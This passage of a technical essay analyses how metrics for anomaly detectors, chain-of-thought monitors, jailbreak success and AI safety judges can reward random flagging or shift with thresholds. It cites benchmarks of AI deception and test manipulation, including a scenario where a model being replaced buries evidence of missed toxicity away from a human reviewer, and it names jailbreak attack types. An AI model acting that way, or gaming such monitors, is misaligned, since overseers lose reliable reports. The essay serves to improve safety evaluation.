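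*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes another option, in which each anomalous stretch counts as a single event. In a series of 100,000 points with ten such stretches of 500 points each, a random flagger with a flag rate of 0.01 catches about ten events and raises 950 false alarms. If each false alarm counts once, the flagger's F1 is 0.02, and it can't get above 0.08 at any flag rate. According to *TimeSeriesBench*, the drawback is that this method ignores how long each anomaly lasts.

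Other repairs keep the adjustment but make it harder to earn:

- PA%K, which Kim and colleagues proposed, credits the whole stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, chance F1 in the example peaks at about 0.30.
- A delay limit credits the stretch only if the detector flags one of its first k points. With k at 10, the peak is about 0.37.
- A third rule credits only the points from the first flag onwards. This hardly helps, because at a flag rate of 0.01 the first flag comes after about 100 points on average, and chance F1 is still 0.81.

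*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) similarly gives less credit the later the first flag comes. Researchers still use the original rule, however. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) acknowledges that it can overstate performance and reports it alongside plain F1 and PA%K averaged over all values of K.

Lyu tested the replacements by measuring how often uninformative anomaly scores reach 90% of the best real detector's result. None of the replacements did badly with a single attempt per series. Uninformative scores reached that level on at most 2% of the UCR series under PA%K and the metrics based on precision and recall, and on 4% to 5% under those based on the ROC curve. Affiliation F1, which rewards flags for being close in time to an anomaly, was the worst at 11%.

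But when Lyu kept the best of 41 uninformed attempts, affiliation F1 failed on 98% of the series and the ROC metrics on 60% to 64%, while PA%K and most of the precision-recall metrics failed on 6% to 14%. When a series has only one anomalous stretch, the area under the ROC curve for random scores varies widely around 0.5, so one of 41 attempts often scores high. The area under the precision-recall curve stays near the base rate. The size of the effect depends on the data. On one of the other benchmarks, the real detectors scored too high for random scores to match, and on another, even several precision-recall metrics failed on at least a quarter of the series.

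### What a fair random flagger looks like here

An evaluator can also keep a lenient metric and correct it for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for a metric that gives partial credit within a buffer around each anomaly, because a wider buffer also raises the score of random flags. It uses the skill score formula with a random detector as the reference. If chance F1 is 0.91, a detector with an adjusted F1 of 0.95 has a skill of only (0.95 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) = 0.44.

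However, the random detector has to match the real one in how its flags cluster, as well as in its flag rate. The formula for H assumes scattered flags, but many detectors flag in runs because their scores change smoothly over time. Suppose a detector flags 1% of points in runs of 50. If these runs fell at random, they would touch only about 10% of the stretches, instead of 99%, and chance F1 would be about 0.16, so an F1 of 0.95 is impressive. One way to get the right baseline is to slide the detector's whole pattern of flags along the series by random amounts and rescore it each time, which preserves both the number of flags and their clustering.

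Point adjustment therefore favours detectors whose flags are scattered. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also warns that sparse flags can earn full credit for an anomalous stretch, regardless of how good the rest of the detection is.

### Any flagged step in a transcript

Random flagging can also score high when a monitor checks an AI agent's work step by step but is scored on whole transcripts. Suppose each transcript has 200 steps and the evaluator counts a harmful transcript as caught if the monitor flags any step in it. A monitor that flags 1% of steps at random catches 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of the harmful transcripts.

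Random flagging can look like skill if the evaluator counts false alarms per step. The false-alarm rate is then 1%, while the monitor appears to catch 87% of the harm, a difference of 0.86. Raising the threshold can inflate this difference, from 0.50 when the monitor flags half of all steps to 0.97 when it flags 2.5%.

Counting harmless transcripts in the same way removes the effect. The random monitor also flags at least one step in 87% of the harmless transcripts, so H − F is zero. Per-step false alarms still help estimate how many alerts people will have to read, but an evaluator can't compare them with a per-transcript hit rate.

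Using the same unit is enough only if the transcripts are about equally long. If harmful transcripts have 200 steps and harmless ones have 50, a monitor that randomly flags 1% of steps will flag 87% of the harmful transcripts and 39% of the harmless ones. Its apparent skill of 0.47 comes entirely from the difference in length. The evaluator can compare transcripts of similar length or calculate the chance level from the actual lengths.

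### Hit rate times specificity

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can read that reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues introduced a score called g-mean² to measure how well this works. In its simple form it is the hit rate times the specificity:

g-mean² = H × (1 − F)

The name comes from the geometric mean of the hit rate and the specificity, which is the square root of this product. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, and one that flags nothing has a hit rate of 0, so both score 0.

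A random monitor with flag rate q has H = F = q and scores q(1 − q). This is 0.09 at a flag rate of 0.9, rises to 0.25 at 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 at 0.1. Raising the threshold can raise or lower the chance level, depending on the starting flag rate, but the chance level never exceeds 0.25.

A g-mean² score above 0.25 shows some ability to tell the cases apart. For a given product of H and 1 − F, their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so H − F is at least 2 × √(g-mean²) − 1. On a single test, a g-mean² of 0.64 therefore implies that H − F is at least 0.60. A score of 0.25 or less is possible with no skill.

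Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used the simple form to follow two small models through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. For four training mixtures, the average score across test categories peaked at 0.39 to 0.64, above the maximum for a random monitor. The paper also reports that the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. A random monitor would gain 0.16 if its flag rate moved from 0.1 to 0.5. Without H and F, a reader can't tell how much of a gain came from better discrimination and how much from a change in flag rate.

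### When the cue causes only some of the answers

Guan and colleagues also defined a version for intervention tests. The evaluator asks the same question many times with and without a cue in the prompt, such as a hint that points to one answer. The monitor should flag the reasoning when the cue influenced the answer. But the model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the cue, so nobody can tell from a single run whether the cue made the difference.

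Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the definition. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. The estimated share of hinted answers that the cue caused is

ρ = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.4, ρ is 0.2. A monitor that flagged exactly the answers the cue caused would then have a raw hit rate of only 0.2 among the hinted answers. The score therefore divides the raw hit rate by ρ, which raises this monitor's rate to 1, and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies the result by the geometric mean of two specificities, one for runs where the cue was present but the model gave a different answer, and one for runs without the cue.

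The chance level follows from this definition by arithmetic. A random monitor flags a share q of every group of runs, so its raw hit rate is q and both specificities are 1 − q. With many runs per question, its score is

min(1, q/ρ) × (1 − q)

At q = ρ = 0.2 this is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The first factor, which scores hits, is 1 because the monitor flags as many of the hinted answers as a perfect monitor would, even though it picks them at random.

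| Flag rate q | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The column for ρ = 1 is the same as the simple form. When ρ is 0.5 or less, the highest possible chance score is 1 − ρ, which the random monitor reaches when its flag rate equals ρ. With ρ at 0.2, raising the threshold until the flag rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 lifts the chance score from 0.50 to 0.80.

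Small samples lower these figures. If a question has only four hinted answers, a random monitor with a flag rate of 0.2 misses all four 41% of the time, which makes its capped hit rate 0. Otherwise its capped hit rate is 1, so the average is 0.59 instead of 1. Evaluators who average over questions with few runs should simulate the chance level instead of using the formula.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) defines its monitorability score for each question as the capped hit rate, without a specificity term. A monitor that flagged every run would therefore get a perfect score.

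### How much this affects published scores

A random monitor scores high only if its flag rate is close to or above ρ. A monitor with high specificity flags few of the runs that it shouldn't, so its matched chance level, which is the score of a random monitor with the same specificity, is usually low. For example, a random monitor with a specificity of 0.98 flags 2% of runs and scores 0.04 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.10 when ρ is 0.2, although it still scores 0.39 when ρ is 0.05.

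In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and measured whether a monitor could still detect misleading cues in medical questions. For one model, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit. The capped hit rate can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.87 means that the average specificity was at least 0.87. A random monitor could match that score only if ρ were 0.13 or less, and could match 0.62 only if ρ were 0.38 or less. The more often the cues changed the model's answer, the harder it is to attribute these scores to chance, so readers need ρ to interpret them.

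Small values of ρ may be becoming more common. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) remark in *Value Leakage* that tests based on hints are often less informative about recent models, because those models ignore the hints. If a hint has no effect, the true ρ is zero.

Evaluators leave out questions where the cue appears to have no effect, but a weak filter lets some through. Fu and colleagues ran each question eight times with the cue and eight times without it, and kept the question if p₁ was greater than p₀. Suppose the cue does nothing and the model gives the hinted answer half the time in both conditions. p₁ will still be greater than p₀ about 40% of the time by chance, and five hinted answers with the cue against four without it give an estimated ρ of 0.2. Fu and colleagues required the question to pass for the model both before and after training, which cuts the 40% to about 16%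 if the two tests are independent. Xiong and colleagues were stricter and kept only cases where the cue changed at least 5% of outputs. They used the simple form, so a low ρ did not inflate their scores. In the adjusted form, a 5% filter could still admit a ρ of 0.05, at which a random monitor can reach 0.95.

### An upper bound on causal recall

Even for a monitor with real skill, the capped hit rate does not measure what its name suggests. Fu and colleagues define causal recall as the share of answers caused by the cue that the monitor flags. They prove that this share lies between two limits:

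max(0, (H + ρ − 1) / ρ) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, H / ρ)

Here H is the raw hit rate among the hinted answers. The upper limit is the capped hit rate, so g-mean² reflects the reading of the data most favourable to the monitor. Guan and two colleagues independently derived equivalent limits in a note dated 20 October 2026.

Suppose 100 runs with the cue give the hinted answer, the cue caused 20 of those answers, and the monitor flags 20 of the 100 runs. Causal recall is 1 if the monitor flagged exactly the 20 runs where the cue caused the answer, and 0 if it flagged 20 others, but the counts are the same in both cases. A monitor that flagged 20 runs at random would have an expected causal recall of 0.2 but a capped hit rate of 1. The limits on causal recall narrow as ρ rises. They are 0.50 and 0.75 when ρ is 0.8 and the raw hit rate is 0.6, and they coincide if the model never gives the hinted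 answer without the cue.

Fu and colleagues calculated two scores by multiplying each limit by the specificity on runs with the cue. They did this for three models, before and after three kinds of training meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. The score based on the upper limit was higher after training in all 27 comparisons, and the one based on the lower limit was higher in 26. On single tasks, the two scores could move in opposite directions. For one model on logic questions with answer cues, the upper score rose by 12 points on a 100-point scale while the lower one fell by 6.

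The lower limit also mostly prevents random flagging from scoring high. By the same arithmetic as before, a random monitor's score is at most ρ / 4 when there are enough runs per question, so it never exceeds 0.25, and at q = ρ = 0.2 it is 0. Fu and colleagues report averages from 0.36 to 0.83 with the lower limit, all higher than a random monitor could be expected to reach.

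## Safety rates that count flags

AI safety evaluators often have no labels and report a judge's flag rate as a property of the tested model. They call the flagged share of outputs the model's violation rate and the rest its safe rate. If the test prompts are jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, evaluators usually call the flagged share the attack success rate. All three are flag-count safety rates.

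### Why a higher threshold cannot lower the safe rate

The violation rate is the flag rate q. Raising τ can't increase q, so it can't lower the safe rate, 1 − q. This holds whatever the model did and however accurate the judge is. Each harmful output that the judge misses counts as safe.

The table below gives the safe rates of three hypothetical models. The judge is the example detector from the opening section, and its hit and false-alarm rates are assumed to be the same for all three. In the last column, the judge's scores are random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

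| Threshold τ | No harmful outputs | 10% harmful | All harmful | Any model, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 73% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 99.4% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

With random scores, the threshold alone sets the safe rate, so a model that always does harm gets the same safe rate as one that never does. The example detector ranks the three models correctly in every row. But at τ = 0.95 it gives the entirely harmful model a safe rate of 95%, higher than the 80% it gives the harmless model at τ = 0.3.

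### ESRRSim at three thresholds

Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, report a safe rate of this kind. The paper comes from Amazon and introduces ESRRSim, an automated benchmark for behaviour such as deceiving users, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored and manipulating safety tests. It puts 1,052 scenarios to 11 language models that write out their reasoning. Each scenario has one checklist for the visible response and another for the reasoning, with roughly ten criteria on each. The judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324, decides which criteria apply and quotes evidence for each one it marks. The score is a weighted share:

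score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights run from 0.7 for weak or ambiguous signs to 1.0 for direct evidence. The detection rate is the share of scenarios that score above τ (0.3 by default), and the safe rate is the share of remaining scenarios. At the default threshold, detection rates ranged from 14.45% for glm-5 to 72.72% for Qwen3-235B.

In an appendix, Kumarage and colleagues vary τ from 0.1 to 0.5. The table below compares glm-5 with its predecessor, glm-4.7.

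| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 detection rate | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| glm-5 safe rate | 52% | 86% | 97% |
| glm-4.7 detection rate | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| glm-4.7 rate / glm-5 rate | 1.9 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| Gap in percentage points | 41 | 56 | 48 |

On these figures, glm-5 behaved safely in either about half the scenarios or nearly all of them, and glm-4.7 was either about twice or almost eighteen times as risky. The 95% confidence interval for glm-5's detection rate at τ = 0.3 runs from 12.45% to 16.70%. It covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of scenarios, not the choice of threshold or the judge's errors.

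### A conflict in the published figures

The appendix's detection rates at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 can't come from the same scores as the paper's main results. A scenario scores zero if the judge marks no criteria as met, so the share of scenarios scoring above 0.1 can't be larger than the share with at least one criterion met. For three models, though, the reported share above 0.1 is larger.

| Model | At least one criterion met (main results) | Score above 0.1 (appendix) |
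|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 25.76% | 48.2% |
| glm-4.7 | 75.48% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.14% | 87.4% |

At the other end of the range, glm-5's rate in the appendix is too low. Its 95th-percentile score in the main results is 0.714, so about 5% of scenarios, or roughly 53, scored at least that high. All of these should count as detections at τ = 0.5, but the appendix rate of 2.9% is only about 30 scenarios. The appendix also describes Qwen3-235B as the riskiest model at every threshold, although glm-4.7's rate in the same appendix is about two points higher at both 0.1 and 0.5.

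The two sets of results do agree at τ = 0.3, where the appendix repeats the 58.27-point gap between the safest and riskiest models. Perhaps the results at other thresholds come from a different run of the judge, but the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

If the main results are right, glm-5's detection rate must be between 14.45% and 25.76% at τ = 0.1, and between about 5% and 14.45% at τ = 0.5. Its safe rate would then rise from 74–86% at τ = 0.1 to 86–95% at τ = 0.5, a smaller change than in the appendix. Based on the same limits for both models, glm-4.7's detection rate would be 2.7 to 5.2 times glm-5's at τ = 0.1 and at most 14 times at τ = 0.5.

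The main results alone also show the effect of the threshold, because the share with at least one criterion met is the detection rate at τ = 0. Between τ = 0 and τ = 0.3, the ratio of glm-4.7's rate to glm-5's rises from 2.9 to 4.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B tie at 74.14% at τ = 0, but at τ = 0.3 they are 17 percentage points apart, at 55.32% and 72.72% respectively. Depending on the threshold, a reader would conclude that the two models are equally risky or that one is clearly safer.

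### Stable ranks and changing levels

Kumarage and colleagues defend their threshold partly by arguing that it hardly affects the ranking of models. They report a Spearman correlation above 0.95 for every pair of thresholds. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Their claim seems about right despite the conflict in the figures. In the main results, the correlation between the rankings at τ = 0 and τ = 0.3 is 0.94.

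Stable ranks support the claim that this judge rates glm-5 safer than glm-4.7, which is enough for someone choosing between them. They don't show how safe glm-5 is or how many times safer it is than glm-4.7. Someone deciding whether glm-5 is safe enough to deploy needs the safety rate itself, which depends on the threshold τ. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold is "inherently normative" and recommend looking at several before high-stakes deployment decisions.

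Agreement between thresholds is also weak evidence that the ranks are right. Every scenario flagged at 0.5 is also flagged at 0.1, and all the scores come from the same judge. If the judge scored one model's cautious style as evasiveness, that model would probably rank too low at every threshold. Comparing the ranks with those from a different judge would be a stronger test.

### Rankings under different judges

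*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three language models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The responses were assessed in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A language model scores responses using the instructions from an existing system, StrongREJECT, which gives refusals zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. For both the classifier and the language model, an attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.5.

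| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

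Across all eight attacks, the rankings from keyword matching and from the StrongREJECT instructions have a Spearman correlation of about −0.46. Eight attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but these rankings show no sign of the agreement that Kumarage and colleagues found between thresholds.

A cut-off of 0.5 means something different on each judge's scale, so using it for both doesn't make them comparable. Adjusting the classifier's cut-off wouldn't solve this either, because it would need to be higher to bring the classifier's rate for the translation attack down towards 2.7%, but lower to raise its rate for the fictional scenes towards 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the procedures chose among several responses to the same request.

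### How many attempts count as one

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each request and was counted as successful if at least one response succeeded, while the second got only one response. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

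Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the original requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, which had ranked among the safest models in an earlier study. They sampled 50 responses per request at a setting that makes outputs more varied, and the success rate was 83%.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts, just as random flags accumulate over the steps of a transcript. If every response is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them independently, 392 attempts will produce at least one false "success" 98% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this problem for Best-of-N, an attack that may try up to 10,000 variations of a request. Human labels showed that the attack benefited disproportionately from false positives.

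Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. Success in one attempt, for example, should not be compared with success in 392 attempts. Accuracy depends on the judge's errors.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Kumarage and colleagues had two experts rate 70 of the scenarios and their checklists for relevance, realism and effectiveness. The experts did not label the models' outputs, so the judge's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are unknown.

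With those two rates, an evaluator can estimate the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction from the opening section:

s = (q − F) / (H − F)

In the opening example, the judge flagged 27% of outputs at a low threshold, where H was 0.9 and F was 0.2, and the correction recovered the true rate of 10%. Suppose a high threshold lowers H to 0.3 and F to 0.01. The judge then flags only 3.9% of the same outputs, so the reported safe rate rises from 73% to 96.1%, but the corrected rate is still 0.029 / 0.29, or 10%.

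In ESRRSim, the correction could raise or lower glm-5's 14.45%. The true rate would be about 6% if the judge had a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, but 26% if those rates were 0.5 and 0.02. A judge with a very low hit rate could miss far more. *Catching One in Five* calculates that if a judge with a hit rate of about 0.2 gives a reported rate of 10%, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. The paper treats this as a rough illustration, because it measured the hit rate per failure pattern, while the formula needs it per conversational turn.

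Ratios between models are also sensitive to false alarms. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the ratio of their true rates is (q₁ − F) / (q₂ − F), where q₁ and q₂ are their flag rates. At τ = 0.3, glm-4.7's true rate would be 4.9 times glm-5's if F were zero, 6.9 times if F were 0.05 and 13.6 times if F were 0.10. The order of the models would stay the same as long as H was greater than F.

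### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, H − F, is the Peirce score, which is zero for a random flagger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing. If the judge is only slightly better, a small error in an estimated rate can cause a large error in the result. For example, if H is 0.25, F is 0.20 and 10% of outputs are harmful, the judge flags 20.5%. With the exact rates, the correction returns 10%. If the evaluator estimates F as 0.21 instead, the correction returns −12.5%.

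Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. Its film data included only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. On its Amazon data, the correction changed the rates but not the order of the catalogues.

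*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Its judge, which decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs in a calibration set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others (3.2%). Any flag rate below 3.2% therefore becomes a corrected rate of zero. This is sensible when estimating a share, but in a safety report such a zero could look like proof that the model did no harm.

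Even a good judge needs many labels when harm is uncommon. Suppose the evaluator in the example above has 1,000 model outputs and estimates H and F from 100 labelled harmful outputs and 100 labelled harmless ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 5.5 percentage points at the low threshold and 4.1 at the high one. For a true rate of 10%, a 95% interval would reach zero at the low threshold and nearly reach it at the high one.

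Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Because 90% of outputs are harmless, an error of one point in F changes the estimate nine times as much as an error of one point in H. The evaluator should therefore label more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues propose a way to adapt the split between the two groups to shorten the confidence interval. Raising the threshold here more than halves H − F, which amplifies errors, but it also makes false alarms so rare that the estimate of F varies much less. A higher threshold therefore doesn't necessarily make the correction less precise.

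### When the judge's errors differ between models

The correction also assumes that H and F apply to the outputs being judged. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but its labels give a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Its hit and false-alarm rates must therefore be 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The Peirce score, H − F, is 0.60 on both, so a judge can have the same accuracy and Peirce score on two systems and still give an unfair comparison. Correcting each system with its own rates gives 50% for both.

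Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges' error rates do differ between systems. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 reported that their judges often misclassified an unusual but safe behaviour of the model as harmful, and that such mistakes were rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured how much one judge's performance can differ between models on an exam-style benchmark. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, H − F was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a confidence interval that included zero. In one case, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident estimate that ranked the more accurate model below the other. In the paper's simulations, a large enough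 difference in judge quality made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports similar instability in safety judges. Measured against 6,642 human labels, several published judges fell to near-random accuracy as the attack, model and topic varied. Every labelled response had already scored above 0.5 with another judge, so the sample left out obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The near-random accuracy therefore applies to responses that look harmful, and a judge's accuracy over all outputs would probably be higher.

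Because that study labelled only flagged responses, it could not estimate H or F, so it multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision. This gives sH, the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful, which excludes false alarms but also leaves out every harmful output the judge missed. For the judge that reported 27% and 3.9%, the corrected rates are 9% and 3%, while the true rate is 10% both times. Raising τ can lower the corrected rate but never raise it, so a model can still look safer without any change in its behaviour.

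### When a raw rate is close to the truth

A raw flag rate can be close to the true rate even when the judge makes many mistakes, because false alarms raise it and misses lower it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published jailbreak judges on human-labelled responses. One dataset has 330 responses, all non-refusals, of which the human labels mark 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. Based on the scores Mu reports, the judge from JailbreakBench made about 30 false alarms and 18 misses. It therefore flagged about 26% of the responses, only four points above the human-labelled rate, despite making about 48 errors.

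The cancellation depends on the base rate. With the same hit rate of about 0.75 and false-alarm rate of about 0.12, the judge would report 13% for a model with a true rate of 2% and about 50% for a model with a true rate of 60%. An evaluator who found the judge nearly unbiased on the first dataset could therefore greatly overstate the harm from a safe model and understate the harm from a dangerous one.

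A more accurate judge reduces this problem. JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It had the lowest false-positive rate on both of Mu's datasets, at 5.8% and 3.9%. Each dataset came from the developers of one of the tested judges, JADES among them, so Mu gives more weight to results that hold on both.

### When a higher threshold is justified

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives real help has good reason to raise τ, because counting every non-refusal would be misleading. A response may appear to comply with a harmful request but contain nothing useful, and Mu notes that this problem motivated StrongREJECT. Raising τ to exclude weak or trivial cases changes the event being measured as well as the flags, so the human labels must use the stricter definition too. JADES matches human labels to two published cut-offs. Scores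 above 0.25 correspond to responses that humans label at least partly successful, and scores above 0.75 to those they label fully successful. The rates at these cut-offs differ because they measure different events, and evaluators can check both against human labels.

In ESRRSim, however, a higher τ doesn't reliably exclude trivial violations, because the score mostly measures how many criteria a response meets. In one published scenario, the tested model plays an AI system at a drug company and must help prepare its own replacement. The checklist has 14 criteria with a total weight of 13.75. Ten of them carry the full weight of 1.0. One of these ten is recommending that evidence of missed toxicity go in a technical appendix instead of the summary that the human reviewer would see. A response that met four of the ten would score 4 / 13.75 = 0.29, so it would count as safe at τ = 0.3. A response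 with many weaker signs could score higher and be flagged.

Kumarage and colleagues also report a critical-violation rate, which counts only criteria with a weight of at least 0.7. Because 0.7 is the lowest weight a criterion can have, this rate must equal the any-violation rate. The match across all 11 models is therefore not evidence that the scenarios elicit substantive misconduct, as they take it to be. Setting the minimum weight at 0.9 would limit the count to strong evidence, which raising τ does not do.

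Kumarage and colleagues have a better argument for τ = 0.3, which is that it gives the widest gap between the safest and riskiest models. If the judge makes the same errors on every model, the gap in flag rates between two models is

q₁ − q₂ = (s₁ − s₂)(H − F)

The true rates, s₁ and s₂, don't change with τ if the definition of harm stays the same. The gap is therefore widest where the Peirce score, H − F, is highest, so the evaluator needs no labels to find the threshold that best separates harmful from harmless outputs by that score. This method doesn't give the values of H or F, and it stops working if the judge's errors differ between models.

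An evaluator can check whether a higher threshold is justified by labeling a small sample of the outputs that would lose their flags. In the opening example, removing 162 false alarms is a good reason to raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, but the new safe rate of 94% would include the 48 harmful outputs that also lose their flags, along with those the judge had already missed.

If the evaluator raises τ between two releases of a model, the old release's detection rate needs to be recalculated at the new threshold. In the ESRRSim appendix, glm-4.7's detection rate falls from 70.5% at τ = 0.3 to 51.3% at τ = 0.5. Comparing its old rate with a successor's rate at the new threshold would show an improvement of about 19 points even if both releases had the same scores. If the evaluator has kept the old scores, the recalculation requires no further runs of the model or the judge.

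## Thresholds on learned scores

A rainfall threshold of 10 mm means the same amount of rain whichever model made the forecast. A trained classifier's scores have no such unit. They usually lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but cases that score 0.5 may be events half the time with one classifier and 2% of the time with another. Moving τ between two releases of a model can create a false improvement, as in the ESRRSim figures. So can a change in the scores while τ stays at 0.5.

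### Same ranking, different flags

Suppose an engineer squares every score from a detector whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. But a case now passes a threshold of 0.5 only if its original score was above √0.5, or about 0.71. If the original scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the flag rate drops from 50% to 29%. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the ROC curve unchanged but can change which point on the curve a given threshold corresponds to.

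Engineers often apply one such rescaling on purpose. Temperature scaling corrects a classifier whose scores are too extreme by dividing the log-odds of each score, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T, the temperature. A cut of c on the new scale then acts like this cut on the old one:

old cut = c^T / (c^T + (1 − c)^T)

| Cut on the new scale | Acts like, at T = 2 | Acts like, at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
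| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.99998 |

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. This raises the effective threshold for cuts above 0.5, lowers it for cuts below 0.5, and leaves a cut of 0.5 unaffected. If an evaluator recalibrates a judge this way without changing the cut, the amount of harm reported can only fall or stay the same at a cut of 0.7, and can only rise or stay the same at 0.3.

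Retraining a detector usually changes the scale of its scores as well as how it ranks examples. If the new version gives lower scores overall, the same threshold is effectively stricter.

### The Perspective API

The best-documented example is the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score how toxic a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without giving users version numbers. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026.

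Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of the retraining. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings that its creators had scored with the service before September 2020. With the threshold still at 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

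About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it. An order-preserving rescaling can add labels or remove them, but not both, so the 232 gains show that retraining also changed the ranking. Still, about 98% of the changes removed the label, as raising the threshold would. The counts alone don't show which version was right more often.

The retraining also affected rankings of language models. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models, had scored their outputs on different dates and kept the old results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. The toxic share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

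Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the changes. They recommend rescoring old outputs whenever a paper compares them with new ones. Maintainers of a benchmark that keeps adding models should keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control results change, they should rescore every model. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation service could cause the same problem, because users call it by a name that always points to the latest version.

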